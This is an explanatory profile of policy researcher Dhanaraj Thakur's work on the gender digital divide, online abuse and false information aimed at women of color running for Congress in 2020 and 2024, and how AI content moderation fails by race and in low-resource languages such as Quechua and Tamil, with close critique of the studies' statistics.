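# Dhanaraj Thakur on AI, elections and online harms

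## Thakur's career and the ideas behind his research

Dhanaraj Thakur is a public policy researcher who studies how digital technology, and more recently artificial intelligence, affects who can take part in democratic politics. He directs the Fair Technology Initiative at the Multiracial Democracy Project, a program of George Washington University Law School that works with civil rights organizations. Before moving there in January 2026, he led research at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit in Washington, DC. Most of his work on online abuse, elections and AI dates from those years.

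Thakur's main contribution to the debate on AI and democracy is to measure online harms separately by race, gender and language. An average over a whole electorate can look tolerable even when one group receives far more than its share of the abuse, or when people who post in Spanish get weaker protection than people who post in English. He then asks what companies and governments should do about these differences.

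The law school program opened as the Emerging Technologies Initiative, with Thakur as its first director. The Multiracial Democracy Project now lists it under the newer name. The program's premise, according to GW Law (2026), is that AI will reproduce existing inequities unless people deliberately build in safeguards. Thakur and the law professor Arturo Carrillo are developing a framework for assessing how state AI bills would affect civil rights, since states make most AI policy in the US. Thakur has also studied whether data centers cluster in neighborhoods of color, with Samantha Bradshaw and Nirvana Saboorian.

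### Jamaica, London, Atlanta

Thakur earned two undergraduate degrees in Jamaica, in computer studies and international relations, and a master's in development studies at the London School of Economics. He then worked in community development for the Jamaican government, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, which hosted him while he was a doctoral student at Georgia Tech. In those years he did fieldwork in Jamaica, West Africa and Central Asia on mobile phone use, telecoms reform and telecenters (shared places where people without a connection can get online).

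Thakur's dissertation, *Online Deliberation Among Regional Civil Society Groups* (Thakur, 2010), already took the approach of his later work. He studied the email lists of three Caribbean groups, one dealing with information technology, another with fisheries and the marine environment, and the third with HIV, drug abuse and other problems of vulnerable communities. In the political theory he drew on, deliberation means that people who disagree give reasons, answer one another and reconsider. To count each of these, he classified a sample of threads and sentences using a written codebook. Two fellow students also coded material so that he could test whether different readers reached the same result. He also interviewed participants.

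He found that a wider mix of countries and occupations could raise the share of reasoned argument in a conversation, as could the presence of the list's moderator, though the strength of the effect varied by list. But as participants replied to each other more, the emails were less evenly distributed among them. He also found at most one significant correlation among the three parts of deliberation on any list. These are correlations from three email lists, so they don't establish general rules about online debate. His starting point was political inequality in the Caribbean, and his method was to classify the messages and then look for patterns by group. Both the motive and the method return in his research on American elections.

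He went on to teach political science at Tennessee State University and the University of the West Indies, according to his Tech Policy Press biography, *Dhanaraj Thakur*. He then became senior research manager at the Alliance for Affordable Internet, a coalition that presses for cheaper connections in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The problem there was often that available money went unspent. In March 2018, the Alliance estimated in *Universal Service and Access Funds* that African public funds had not used US$408 million they had collected to widen internet access.

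### From who is online to what happens there

The World Wide Web Foundation, which the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee set up in 2009, had started the alliance. In September 2018 the Web Foundation (2018) created the post of research director and gave it to Thakur. Much of the foundation's research concerned the gender digital divide, the difference between men's and women's access to the internet and use of it. Its measure was this:

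gap = (% of men online − % of women online) ÷ % of women online

The Web Foundation's *Measuring the digital divide* (2018) explains the reasoning behind the formula. At the time, about 51% of the world's men and 45% of its women were online. Dividing the difference by the women's share gives a gap of 13.4%. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, divided the same difference by the men's share and reported 11.6%. The foundation preferred its method because it shows how many more women would have to come online, relative to those already there, to reach parity, and because it sets governments a more ambitious target. The second reason is an advocate's, though anyone with the two percentages can calculate either figure.

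By March 2020 the foundation was reporting that men were 21% more likely than women to be online, and 52% more likely in the least developed countries. The calculation comes from *The gender gap in internet access* (2020), by the foundation's Carlos Iglesias. He used Economist Intelligence Unit data in which 65% of men and 59% of women were online, but applying the formula to those two averages gives only about 10%. He probably got 21% by working out the gap for each country and then averaging the gaps, as he did for his regional figures. With this method, countries with very wide gaps raise the average. For South Asia, where 37% of men and 18% of women were online, it gives 137% instead of 106%. The 21% figure is still defensible, because the ITU's own data, 58% and 48%, yield it directly. Thakur was head of research when the analysis appeared, but Iglesias did the work, and the foundation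 had adopted the formula before Thakur took the post.

Thakur again had a supporting role in the Web Foundation's largest study of the period, *Women's Rights Online* (2020). Chenai Chair, Ingrid Brudvig and Calum Cameron led it, and the credits list Thakur, Iglesias and Ana Rodriguez as support. The team ran focus groups and interviews and surveyed almost 10,000 women and men in Colombia, Ghana, Indonesia and Uganda. The gender gap in basic access was fairly narrow in three of the four countries, but in Uganda men were 43% more likely to be online. The researchers also measured what they called meaningful connectivity, which takes in speed, data allowance, type of device and how regularly a person can connect. In Colombia the gap was 1% in basic access but 17% in meaningful connectivity.

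A country could nearly close the gap between the numbers of men and women online and still leave women with a worse experience there. The same survey found that, among people who were connected, men were 29% more likely than women to post comments about political, social or economic issues. Women worried more about their privacy, and 54% of them would let companies use none of their data, compared with 47% of men. People in the focus groups connected the misuse of personal data with harassment. These findings don't prove that fear of harassment kept women from posting about politics, but they raise the possibility, which a count of connections can't test.

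The foundation was shifting its attention from access to online harm as much as Thakur was. GSMA's *A toolkit for researching women's internet access and use* (2018), which the foundation wrote with the alliance and two other bodies, already lists safety and harassment among the barriers that interviewers should ask about. In March 2020 Berners-Lee linked the two problems in a public letter, citing the 21% gap and, as AFP (2020) reported, a survey in which over half of the young women questioned had experienced violence online. In the version the Benton Institute published as *Why the web needs to work for women and girls*, he singled out harms to women of color and LGBTQ+ people. Thakur made online harm the center of his next job.

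### The research agenda of 2021

Thakur's job at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) was also new. CDT's job advertisement (2020) asked for someone to launch a research program that would inform the organization's policy advocacy, and Thakur was working there by early October 2020. In an interview for TheBridge's profile *Dhanaraj Thakur*, he said that governments should spend more on testing their policies and be ready to change them based on the results. But CDT takes positions on how platforms and governments should behave, and this has some influence on what its researchers count, though it doesn't make their counts wrong.

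In September 2020 CDT held a workshop on disinformation, race and gender. Five months later, Thakur and DeVan Hankerson published the research agenda that grew out of it, *Facts and their Discontents* (Thakur and Hankerson, 2021). They reviewed work in fields as different as computer science and gender studies, and concluded that researchers had learned a fair amount about who produces false information and how it spreads, but rather little about how it affects people of color, women and LGBTQ people. They thought this gap was unfair and could also weaken the research, because many campaigns gain credibility by drawing on existing prejudices or grievances, and a researcher who leaves out race and gender may miss how those campaigns work.

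Their best example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation that ran Twitter accounts posing as African American activists around the 2016 election. The operators built an audience by posting against racism and in praise of Black achievement, then shared misleading content with it. The communication scholar Deen Freelon found that these fake activists drew more engagement than any other identity the operators assumed, but Thakur and Hankerson say plainly that evidence of effects on votes or opinions was missing.

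The agenda also supplies most of the vocabulary for Thakur's later work. It defines disinformation as false information that people design to mislead and spread online in a coordinated way, often for a political, social or economic goal. Misinformation is false information that a person shares without meaning harm. An operative who invents a false polling date and pushes it through fake accounts is spreading disinformation, but an aunt who believes the message and forwards it to the family WhatsApp group is spreading misinformation. Researchers usually see only the message, which is the same in both cases, so they use the joint term "mis- and disinformation" for false information whatever the sharer's motive.

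Coordination is nearly as hard to pin down as intent. Thakur and Hankerson ask how far shared belief in patriarchy or white supremacy might itself coordinate a campaign. Counting people who merely think alike as coordinated would make their definition too broad, since almost all false political content would then meet the coordination requirement.

Gendered disinformation consists of false or misleading claims that attack someone through their gender, often to push women out of public life. One example would be a made-up story that a woman candidate is too unstable to govern. At the workshop, the political scientist Gabrielle Bardall distinguished it from online gender-based violence, such as a threat to hurt the candidate, which need not contain any false claim. The two can occur together. In one international survey that the agenda cites, about 42% of women legislators said that people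 had spread sexualized images of them online, often through fake accounts.

An intersectional approach means studying how race, gender and other identities act together, instead of one at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw developed the idea to describe women of color facing racism and sexism at once. Thakur and Hankerson illustrate it with a study of selected congressional candidates in 2020, in which women of color faced more abuse than any other group, while men of color received about as much as white men. Comparing candidates by race alone would have combined those two results and understated the abuse women of color faced. Similarly, in Amnesty International's 2018 figures for Twitter, women of color were 34% more likely than white women to appear in abusive tweets, and Black women were 84% more likely.

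Thakur and Hankerson acknowledge the objection that researchers could keep dividing the population into ever smaller groups, and reply that broad categories can hide how a campaign exploits several prejudices at once. That is true, but smaller groups still mean fewer cases and less reliable estimates. Thakur and Hankerson found no significant study of disinformation that took this approach, and they included their own research in the criticism.

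Content moderation is how platforms find, remove, downrank or leave up what users post, using human reviewers, software or both. Warning labels are one of the milder tools, and they offer the clearest example of unequal treatment in this research. The campaign group Avaaz examined ten of the most popular Facebook posts in English, and ten in Spanish, that repeated unsubstantiated claims about the 2020 election. Facebook had labelled five of the English posts and one of the Spanish posts. The sample was tiny and Avaaz called the data preliminary, but other people who monitored Spanish-language content told reporters much the same. Thakur and Hankerson attribute the gap to training, because both the algorithms and the human moderators were trained on English material.

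Some of the questions they set for the field are practical. One is whether a warning label works as well on the false claim that Kamala Harris is not a US citizen as on a false claim about voting by mail. Another is what a platform should do with a post that is both untrue and abusive, since a prompt to check the facts addresses only the falsehood. Other questions concern access to evidence. Researchers had concentrated on text, partly because Twitter made some of its data public, and knew much less about video, images and private messaging. Researchers also needed a way to get company data without exposing communities whose privacy earlier researchers had failed to respect.

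The list reflects an idea about measurement. Thakur and Hankerson thought that researchers would have a better chance of detecting harm from false information aimed at a narrow target, such as Black voters or a Latina candidate. A rumor that mobile phone masts cause COVID-19 has no particular target, so its harm is diffuse and difficult to find. Testing the idea required better data, since they acknowledge that much of what they knew about 2020 came from news reports. The gap they considered most immediate was the lack of an analysis of false information by race and gender together. They took this on as editors of *An Unrepresentative Democracy*, a study of candidates for Congress that CDT published in October 2022.

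## Measuring online abuse of women of color who run for Congress

Earlier research on online abuse of American politicians mostly studied a few famous women, such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, so it provided little evidence about ordinary candidates. *An Unrepresentative Democracy*, which Thakur and Hankerson edited, compares a broad sample of candidates from 2020. Thakur, Michal Luria, Hankerson and Saiph Savage wrote the first part, a count of abusive and false tweets. Maria Rodriguez, Thakur, Hankerson and Miriam Valdovinos wrote the second part, which draws on interviews. In 2024 Thakur and a different team made a similar count, using language models instead of human readers.

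### Coding the 2020 tweets by hand

The researchers started from a list of 1,149 people who ran for the House or Senate in November 2020 and found Twitter accounts for 958 of them. They divided these candidates by party, gender, race and chamber, then picked at random within each group to get a stratified random sample of 292. The sample contained 147 white men, 65 white women, 42 men of color and 38 women of color. Of the women of color, 20 were African American, 11 were Latina, four were Asian American or Pacific Islander, and three were multiracial or of Middle Eastern or North African background.

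For each candidate, the team randomly selected up to 400 tweets from October and November 2020 that mentioned, replied to or quoted the candidate. That came to 103,952 tweets, and ten coders read them all. The team preferred people to software because a program may detect a slur without identifying its target or whether the writer is reclaiming it.

The coders first excluded tweets that weren't about the candidate, since many only tagged a politician to get attention. That left 49,052 tweets, and every percentage below is a share of those unless the text says otherwise. For each tweet, the coders recorded the writer's stance, the main subject, any mention of the candidate's identity, any of 15 types of abuse, and any mis- or disinformation. Two lead researchers checked the claims that coders couldn't verify. The Thakur and Hankerson codebook restricts false information to claims about the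 candidate or the candidate's policies, party or campaign. But the published report also counts general falsehoods, such as the claim that mail-in ballots are fraudulent, so a tweet counted as false doesn't always make a false claim about the candidate.

In a trial week, two coders labelled each tweet in a batch equal to about 5% of the data. The team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

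κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the coders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. The scores were 0.52 for both abuse and false information, 0.47 for the main subject and 0.61 for stance, which researchers usually call moderate. If both coders call 12.6% of tweets abusive, the rate in the full study, a kappa of 0.52 means they agree on about 90% of tweets, largely because most are plainly harmless. When one coder marks a tweet as abusive, the other agrees only about 58% of the time.

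The team accepted these scores because judgments about abuse are subjective. After the trial week, only one coder read each tweet. Random disagreement tends to make differences between groups look smaller, but a consistent bias could create false ones, and the coders could see which candidate each tweet concerned.

### What the coders found

| Candidates | False information | Abuse | Both together | Positive stance |
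|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women of color (38) | 6.0% | 12.2% | 3.3% | 56.3% |
| Men of color (42) | 3.9% | 10.9% | 2.2% | 51.8% |
| White women (65) | 2.8% | 7.5% | 1.6% | 61.4% |
| White men (147) | 3.3% | 15.2% | 1.6% | 35.7% |

The report's best-known finding is that women of color were twice as likely as other candidates to be targeted with false information. The ratio is 2.1 against white women, 1.8 against white men and 1.5 against men of color, so "twice" better describes the comparison with white candidates. The content of the false stories was much the same for every group. African American women had the highest rate, at 7.5%. The other 18 women of color average about 4.4%, not far above men of color, so most of the difference comes from the tweets about African American women.

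White men received the most abuse overall, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that Twitter had already removed more of the abuse aimed at women of color. They noticed, though they didn't count cases, that abuse of white men often responded to something the men had said, while abuse of women of color often had nothing to do with the conversation. For example, when a Latina congresswoman posted about a business owner voting in her district, she received a misogynistic remark about her appearance.

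About 56% of tweets about white men were negative in stance, compared with 35% of tweets about women of color. If every abusive tweet was also negative, then a larger share of the negative tweets about women of color were abusive (35%, compared with 27% for white men).

The type of abuse also differed. Sexism appeared in 30% of the abusive tweets about women of color and 21.5% of those about white women. Racism appeared in 23% of the abusive tweets about women of color, slightly more than for men of color. For African American women, both figures were above 35%. Racist abuse works out to about 4.3% of all tweets about African American women candidates and 0.15% of those about white men.

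The report also finds that women of color received the most violent abuse, four times as much as white candidates and twice as much as men of color. Of the 807 abusive tweets about women of color, 4.7%, or about 38, promoted or incited violence. The same calculation gives about 36 tweets for white men, 13 for men of color and five for white women. This category also includes tweets urging other people to harass a candidate. The coders recorded almost no direct or indirect threats against anyone, perhaps because Twitter had deleted them. The difference between the groups may well be real, but with so few tweets, a handful of abusive threads could have changed it considerably.

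Identity was the main subject of 6.2% of tweets about women of color, 2.2% of those about white women and 0.4% of those about white men. Among these tweets, 29% of those about women of color mentioned both race and gender, compared with 5% or less for every other group. The codebook's example of an identity tweet is one in which a colleague defends a candidate against a racist attack, so these figures don't measure hostility.

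### How firm the 2020 differences are

The report's statistical tests (chi-squared tests) find the differences between groups far too large to be chance. But the tests treat each tweet as an independent piece of evidence, and tweets about one candidate aren't independent. A scandal or a viral clip can produce hundreds of similar replies. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

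Here m is the number of tweets per candidate and ρ (rho) measures how alike the tweets about one candidate are. The report doesn't give ρ. If it is 0.05, then with about 174 tweets per candidate, the 6,623 tweets about women of color carry as much information as roughly 690 independent ones. The share of those tweets containing false information would still differ significantly from the shares for white women and white men, but no longer from the share for men of color.

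The team also ran logistic regressions, which estimate how likely a tweet is to contain abuse or false information while holding the candidate's follower count constant. They report that every significant result remained significant, but the cited appendix contains only the chi-squared tests, so readers can't see how large the estimates were or whether the models allowed for clustering by candidate.

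The data also leaves out tweets deleted before the team collected it in May and June 2022, a year and a half after the election. The team suspects that a complete set would look worse for women of color. That's plausible, but there's no way to confirm it from the surviving tweets. The results for smaller subgroups are also less reliable. The 5.6% abuse rate for Asian American women is based on four candidates, and the team warns against generalizing from it.

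### Language models read the 2024 posts

Thakur worked on the next study, *Hated More*, with Müge Finkel, who directs the Ford Institute for Human Security at the University of Pittsburgh, and with computational social scientists at Koç University in Istanbul. Unlike the previous study, it used neither a sample nor human coders. The team collected 809,296 English-language posts from X (formerly Twitter) that mentioned any of 1,031 candidates for Congress between May 20 and August 23, 2024.

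To classify the posts, the researchers further trained existing language models on examples that people had labelled. They looked for offensive speech, defined as words that demean, threaten, insult or ridicule a candidate, such as "You are dumb as a rock." Offensive speech counted as hate speech if it referred to the candidate's identity, such as race, gender, religion or sexual orientation. An example is a post telling a candidate to get ready for deportation.

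On average, 16% of posts contained offensive speech. The rate was 22.6% for Asian American women, 20.9% for African American women and 18% for white women. The rates for Latinas (16.1%), white men and men of color were close to the average.

Hate speech was much rarer, at under 1% of all posts, and much less evenly spread. African American women received it in 3.97% of posts, Asian American women in 1.05% and Latinas in 0.86%. The first figure is 3.8 times the second and 4.6 times the third, which the brief rounds to four and five times. The brief also reports that African American women received seven times as much hate speech as African American men, more than three times as much as white women and more than 18 times as much as white men.

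The "more than three times" figure implies a rate of roughly 1.1% to 1.3% for white women, probably a little above the rates for Asian American women and Latinas. *Intersectional hatred* (Finkel, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper on the same data, reports in its abstract that African American women were four times more likely "than others" to receive hate speech. "Others" here can only mean other women of color. African American women therefore receive hate speech at a much higher rate than any other group, a difference that the category "women of color" is too broad to show.

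In their own account of the results, Thakur and Finkel (2024), in *2024 US Election*, put hate speech at 2.5% of posts for Democratic women of color and 0.13% for Republican women of color, a ratio of 19. Among all women, the rate was higher for Republicans (2.2%) than for Democrats (1.4%). Both findings can be true only if the rate for white Republican women was above 2.2%, which would put them near Democratic women of color. Thakur and Finkel suggest that what candidates say about their identity and which issues they campaign on may affect how much hate they attract, and that a few high-profile candidates could be moving the averages. Neither publication gives the number of Republican women of color, and the 2020 sample had only seven.

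Kamala Harris, then vice president and a candidate for president, was the target of offensive speech and hate speech less often than the women of color running for Congress. Offensive speech appeared in 11.4% of posts mentioning her, compared with 19.1% of posts mentioning them. Hate speech appeared in 0.3% of posts mentioning her and 2.5% of posts mentioning them. Thakur and Finkel point to the excitement when she entered the presidential race during those months, and to her tendency not to campaign on her race and gender.

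A low percentage can still mean a great deal of abuse. The team collected 55,330 posts about Harris, so 11.4% is about 6,300 offensive posts. The average congressional candidate was the subject of 785 posts, of which about 125 were offensive. Both studies measure the share of posts about a candidate that are abusive, but a candidate who has to read them may care more about the total.

### Why the classifiers' error rates matter

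Thakur and Finkel built their own classifiers partly because existing ones didn't perform well enough, but the brief doesn't include error rates for theirs. This is a serious omission because hate speech is so rare here.

In an invented example, a model checks 10,000 posts about each of two groups of candidates for hate speech. Each set contains 50 hateful posts, and the model correctly flags 40 of them. In the first set it also wrongly flags 20 harmless posts, for a total of 60, or 0.6%. Posts about the second group mention race and gender more often, sometimes in support, and the model wrongly flags 200 of the posts that do, for a total of 240, or 2.4%. The published result would show a fourfold gap where none exists, even though the model labels about 98% of the second group's posts correctly.

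The actual figures limit this worry somewhat. White men's reported rate is only about 0.2%, so the model can't have wrongly flagged more than about that share of posts about them. For the whole gap to be an error, the model would have to make many more mistakes on posts about African American women. That could happen, since the 2020 coders found that tweets aimed at women of color were far more often about identity. But those coders, who read the tweets by hand, also found much more racist abuse of African American women. The gap is therefore probably not just classifier error, though the classifiers may have overstated or understated its size. A hand-checked sample, with error rates for each group of candidates, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

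### Reading the two elections together

Abuse made up 12.2% of tweets about women of color in 2020, and offensive speech made up 19.1% of posts mentioning them in 2024. These figures aren't evidence of a rise, because they were measured differently. Human coders identified the abuse in 2020, in tweets from the last weeks of the campaign and its aftermath, leaving out tweets that merely tagged a candidate. In 2024, software identified the offensive speech in posts from the summer, including those that merely tagged a candidate. Dividing the 2020 abuse by all the tweets collected, which is closer to the 2024 method, would lower 12.2% to 5.7%. The National Press Foundation's *Women of Color Candidates Face More Online Threats Than Others* (2022) reported that the 2020 study had found abuse to be increasing, but that study couldn't have shown an increase because it covered only one election.

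The order of the groups is more informative, and much of it changed between 2020 and 2024. White men had the highest rate of abuse in 2020 but an average rate of offensive speech in 2024. Among women of color, Asian American women went from the lowest rate to the highest, and Latinas from the highest to the lowest. Some of this change must come from the different methods, and some from the very small subgroups in 2020. In both years, African American women faced the most hostility directed at their identity.

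Later evidence partly supports the brief's findings. The 2025 conference paper uses the same posts as the brief, so it isn't an independent test. In the Irish Examiner's *Women in politics targeted with more personal, sexualised attacks*, European Commission researchers describe an analysis of 3.2 million replies on X to 88 candidates in the 2024 European Parliament elections. They also used software to score the posts, and found that women got more personal and sexualized attacks than men. This fits the American results on gender but doesn't test the finding about African American women.

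### What the abuse does to candidates

Rodriguez and her coauthors interviewed 13 women of color who had run for Congress in 2020, along with seven campaign staffers, from 14 campaigns in all. Ten of the candidates were Democrats, two were Republicans and one was an independent. Some Republicans the team approached objected to framing the problem as abuse based on gender or race.

Several interviewees called the experience traumatic. One staffer, who filtered the comments, said, "I would describe myself as the liver of this campaign." Another said opponents had darkened a candidate's skin in mailers and social media posts. Mothers of young children faced particular hostility, and one candidate recalled a local Democratic influencer accusing her of using her baby as a prop. Attacks on Facebook could hurt more because candidates knew some of the people behind them.

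The campaigns had few good defenses. Advertising on social media brought in new voters and new abusers. Some candidates handed their accounts to staff, but at least four wrote most of their own posts, often because they couldn't afford help. One staffer described a party protocol of not responding even to false claims, and thought it had sometimes left rumors uncorrected. Most candidates had reported posts to a platform, but only one interviewee had gotten anything removed.

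The candidates believed that their attackers wanted to drive them out of politics. Their belief is good evidence of how the abuse felt, but neither study examined the attackers' motives. Most of the interviewees finished their races, and many stayed in politics. The interviews can't show how many women are deterred by abuse, because women who decided not to run, or who quit before the general election, weren't eligible. To find out, researchers would have to follow people considering a campaign, such as those who sign up for candidate training, and compare those who ran with those who didn't.

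The other evidence on this point is thin. At the launch of the 2024 brief, a co-founder of the advocacy group #ShePersisted said that more and more women tell her they are withdrawing from public advocacy, and that men aren't doing the same (transcript, Center for Democracy & Technology, *Offensive Speech and Hate Speech Targeted at Congressional Candidates*, 2024). She was speaking from experience and gave no figures. Thakur and Finkel note that the proportion of women of color among congressional candidates has fallen since its peak in 2020, but say the reasons need more analysis. Money, party recruitment and the number of winnable seats could all have contributed.

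### What the authors recommend

Most of the recommendations in the 2022 report are for social media companies. Thakur and Hankerson want clear rules against abuse based on race or gender, and a fast way for candidates to report it to specially trained moderators. They ask companies to assess how their ranking systems affect women of color, check political ads for false claims, and keep up enforcement well after election day. They recommend that campaign organizations offer free or cheap training to prepare women of color for campaigning on social media, and test whether resilience training helps. They also want these organizations to create digital security toolkits and promote existing ones better. The 2024 brief repeats much of the advice to platforms in shorter form.

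Neither study tested any of these measures, so the case for them is based on the scale of the problem and on what candidates said they needed. The best-supported recommendation is that companies give independent researchers access to data, including deleted posts about candidates. Researchers could then check whether moderation had hidden the worst abuse of women of color, as Thakur and his colleagues suspect. They also asked researchers to study Facebook, which interviewees had found least responsive to complaints, but the 2024 team again studied only X.

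## How AI moderation fails by race and language, and how platforms pulled back

Both studies of candidates could count only the posts that Twitter, later X, had left online. Thakur has also studied the moderation systems that determine which posts stay up. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), by Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, describes a social media user who kept reporting harassing posts that the platform left up. When the user posted screenshots of the harassment, the platform removed the screenshots.

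### Where a decision can go wrong

Large platforms handle a post in roughly four stages, and both mistakes could have begun at any of them. First, company staff write a rule, such as a ban on hate speech. Thakur objects to rules that ignore the race of the target or depend on what the poster meant. He also objects to how companies translate their rules into other languages. A moderator interviewed for Thakur's *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (2026) described being asked to find Quechua equivalents for terms that the company had written in English and then translated into Spanish. Some of the terms had no equivalent.

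Software then scans the post. A keyword filter looks for listed words, hash matching checks an image's digital fingerprint against those of known banned images, and a classifier estimates the probability that the post breaks a rule. If the probability is high enough, the platform removes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a human reviewer. A screenshot of a racist message contains the same words as the message, so a classifier that uses only the words will give both about the same score. That could explain why the screenshots were removed, but not why the original posts stayed up.

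Human reviewers often work for outside contractors. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, usually after two weeks of training. In an eight-hour shift with an hour's break, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds per item. Some moderators of Tamil posts saw only a machine translation into English, and nobody told them what the original language was. Companies also train classifiers on moderators' decisions, so the classifiers can reproduce mistakes that moderators made in a hurry.

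Finally, a user can appeal a removal or report a post that the platform missed. About 67% of the people Elswah and colleagues surveyed had reported something, but users generally felt that companies didn't tell them the result. Companies often don't translate their rules, so users struggle to know what to argue in an appeal. In North and East Africa, some users ask local civil society groups to raise the matter with contacts inside the company.

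### The argument against race-neutral moderation

Race-neutral moderation applies the same rule whatever the race of the speaker or target. Thakur (2026), in *How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'*, argues that this harms people of color because society doesn't treat everyone the same. His main example, from press reports about Facebook's internal processes, is that the company's AI tools treated hate speech the same whether the target was white or Black, although the abuse of people of color was more severe.

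Moderation software that works equally well for two groups can still leave one of them seeing more abuse. In a hypothetical example, one group of users receives 10 abusive comments per 1,000 and another receives 40, and the software catches 80% of the abuse aimed at each. The first group still sees 2 abusive comments per 1,000, and the second sees 8. The platform would have to catch 95% of the abuse aimed at the second group to reduce that 8 to 2.

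To catch more abuse with the same software, a platform usually has to act on lower scores, which also removes more harmless posts. This is a problem for Thakur, who also complains that platforms remove or downrank posts about racism by people of color. He cites research suggesting that moderation systems confuse discussion of hate speech with hate speech itself. Lowering the threshold for every post that mentions race would make this worse. A platform could partly address both complaints by being stricter with comments sent to people who receive a lot of abuse and more lenient with what those people post, though Thakur doesn't propose this.

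He also criticizes platforms for making intent central to their hate speech rules. People find intent hard to judge, and he thinks AI will almost certainly struggle with it and may leave racist posts online. But a rule that ignored intent would treat a woman who quotes a slur to condemn it the same as the man who sent it to her. To tell them apart, a moderator needs to know who is speaking, to whom and in reply to what. Older classifiers often scored each post alone. Current language models can read a whole thread, so they should do better. Thakur doesn't test one in his essay.

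### Does the comparison with Callais hold?

Thakur thinks the Supreme Court has made the same mistake as the platforms. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 prohibits racial discrimination in voting. Root (2026) reports that on April 29, 2026, the Court voted six to three in Louisiana v. Callais to strike down a majority-Black congressional district. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court held that because the Act hadn't required Louisiana to create the additional district, complying with it gave the state no compelling reason to use race, and the map was an unconstitutional gerrymander.

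Thakur relies on Justice Elena Kagan's dissent, in which she argued that voters who challenge a map will now have to prove a racial motive as well as a loss of voting strength, and will almost never succeed. He sees the majority's reasoning in content moderation too, where companies ignore race and look for bad intent instead of unequal results.

The comparison is partly sound. A court that looks for motive can miss a large difference in outcomes, and so can a company that checks only whether it applied one rule to everyone. But under Callais, voters have to prove what the mapmakers intended, while a moderator tries to judge what a user intended. A closer parallel would be a rule that let Black users object to Meta's software only if they proved that Meta had designed it to harm them.

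Meta is also a private company, and the Constitution's limits on using race apply to states. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the majority said that the First Amendment protects platforms' moderation (Goldman, 2024). The state laws at issue were meant to force platforms to stay politically neutral, according to American Action Forum's *Moody v. NetChoice*. So Callais doesn't stop Meta from adopting race-conscious rules, but a legislature would probably struggle to impose them. Thakur has identified a similar way of thinking about race rather than a shared legal rule.

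Thakur also wants platforms to consider identities other than race. His chapter *Intersectionality and the problems of using artificial intelligence* (2025), in the *Routledge Handbook of Social Media, Law and Society* (2026), edited by Barker and Jurasz, discusses the use of AI tools against online gender-based violence and gendered disinformation. He argues that platforms assess users by different identities but ignore how those identities act together. Companies also use AI to target users and recommend content, which can spread several kinds of oppression at once, so adding more AI to fix the problem may make it worse.

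For example, a company might build one classifier for racism and another for sexism, and both could miss an insult that only makes sense when aimed at a Black woman. Labeling more combinations of identities would address this gap. In his study of Quechua women, Thakur cites the chapter when he warns companies against stopping there, and he wants them to start with the needs of the people who face the most discrimination. Finer labels also create a privacy problem. To protect people by race and gender, a platform has to know or guess both, and it could use the same information to target ads.

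### Four languages with little training data

Low-resource languages have little digital text or labelled data for training AI systems, but they can still have many speakers. Tamil, for example, has about 80 million. About 64% of websites are in English, although only 16% of the world's people speak it.

CDT began a project on four of these languages in late 2023. Mona Elswah wrote the first report, on the Maghrebi Arabic dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia (CDT, 2024). *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) covered Kenya and Tanzania, and *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025) covered India and Sri Lanka. Thakur contributed to both. He alone wrote the fourth report, *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media*, on a group of Indigenous languages in Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador.

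Across the project, the researchers interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff and content creators. They also held focus groups with 25 people in the Maghreb and roundtables with 39 specialists in language technology. In a survey of 562 frequent social media users, they found large differences between the languages.

| Language | Respondents | Had posts removed or restricted | Worried about removals |
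|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 58% | 78% |
| Quechua | 161 | 42% | 69% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 41% | 62% |
| Kiswahili | 143 | 22% | 50% |

The sizes of the Tamil, Arabic and Kiswahili groups were calculated from the published percentages. The survey had no English-speaking comparison group, so it doesn't show that moderation is worse in these languages than in English. It also doesn't show how many removals were mistakes. Digital rights groups distributed the survey, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The Quechua sample was unusually well educated, with 85% holding a university degree.

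The interviews are better evidence of what goes wrong. In one comment Thakur collected, someone accused a woman of speaking nonsense in Quechua "with a dog's mouth," meaning that she wasn't credible. The phrase contains no slur, so a keyword filter has nothing to match. A classifier trained mainly on Spanish and English may never have seen the insult. One company told the CDT researchers that it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review, but a literal translation of this phrase would not convey its meaning to the moderator. People also spell the same Quechua word in different ways. A moderator told Thakur that people express hate in Indigenous languages through whole phrases or concepts, while her company looked for single words.

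Tamil speakers often type in Latin letters and mix in English, but much of the training text comes from formal sources such as government documents and classical literature. Sheng, a variety of Kiswahili popular with young adults, changes so quickly that datasets fall behind. Human reviewers have similar trouble with dialects, since a Tunisian moderator, for instance, may have to judge posts from the Gulf.

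The companies are partly responsible for the scarcity of data. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts working on the same four languages and found that social and political factors also mattered. Elswah and colleagues report that local researchers had already built datasets and lists of slurs, but few companies seemed to use them.

Weak moderation has some advantages for users. Several Quechua speakers said they could post things in Quechua that the platform would probably remove in Spanish. Abusers can do the same. One creator said platforms already filtered certain words in Spanish and English but not in Quechua.

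Thakur looked further at that abuse in 2026. Among survey respondents who described what they had reported to platforms, 27.5% of women mentioned sexual content or harassment, compared with 4.5% of men, or about 11 women and two men. He also collected 28,625 comments on videos by six Quechua women influencers and trained a classifier on English and Spanish examples of abuse. It flagged 15.3% of the comments, but 30.5% of them were wholly or mostly in Quechua, where he didn't expect it to work well. When he left those out and counted only flags with a probability of at least 70%, the rate fell to 5.9%.

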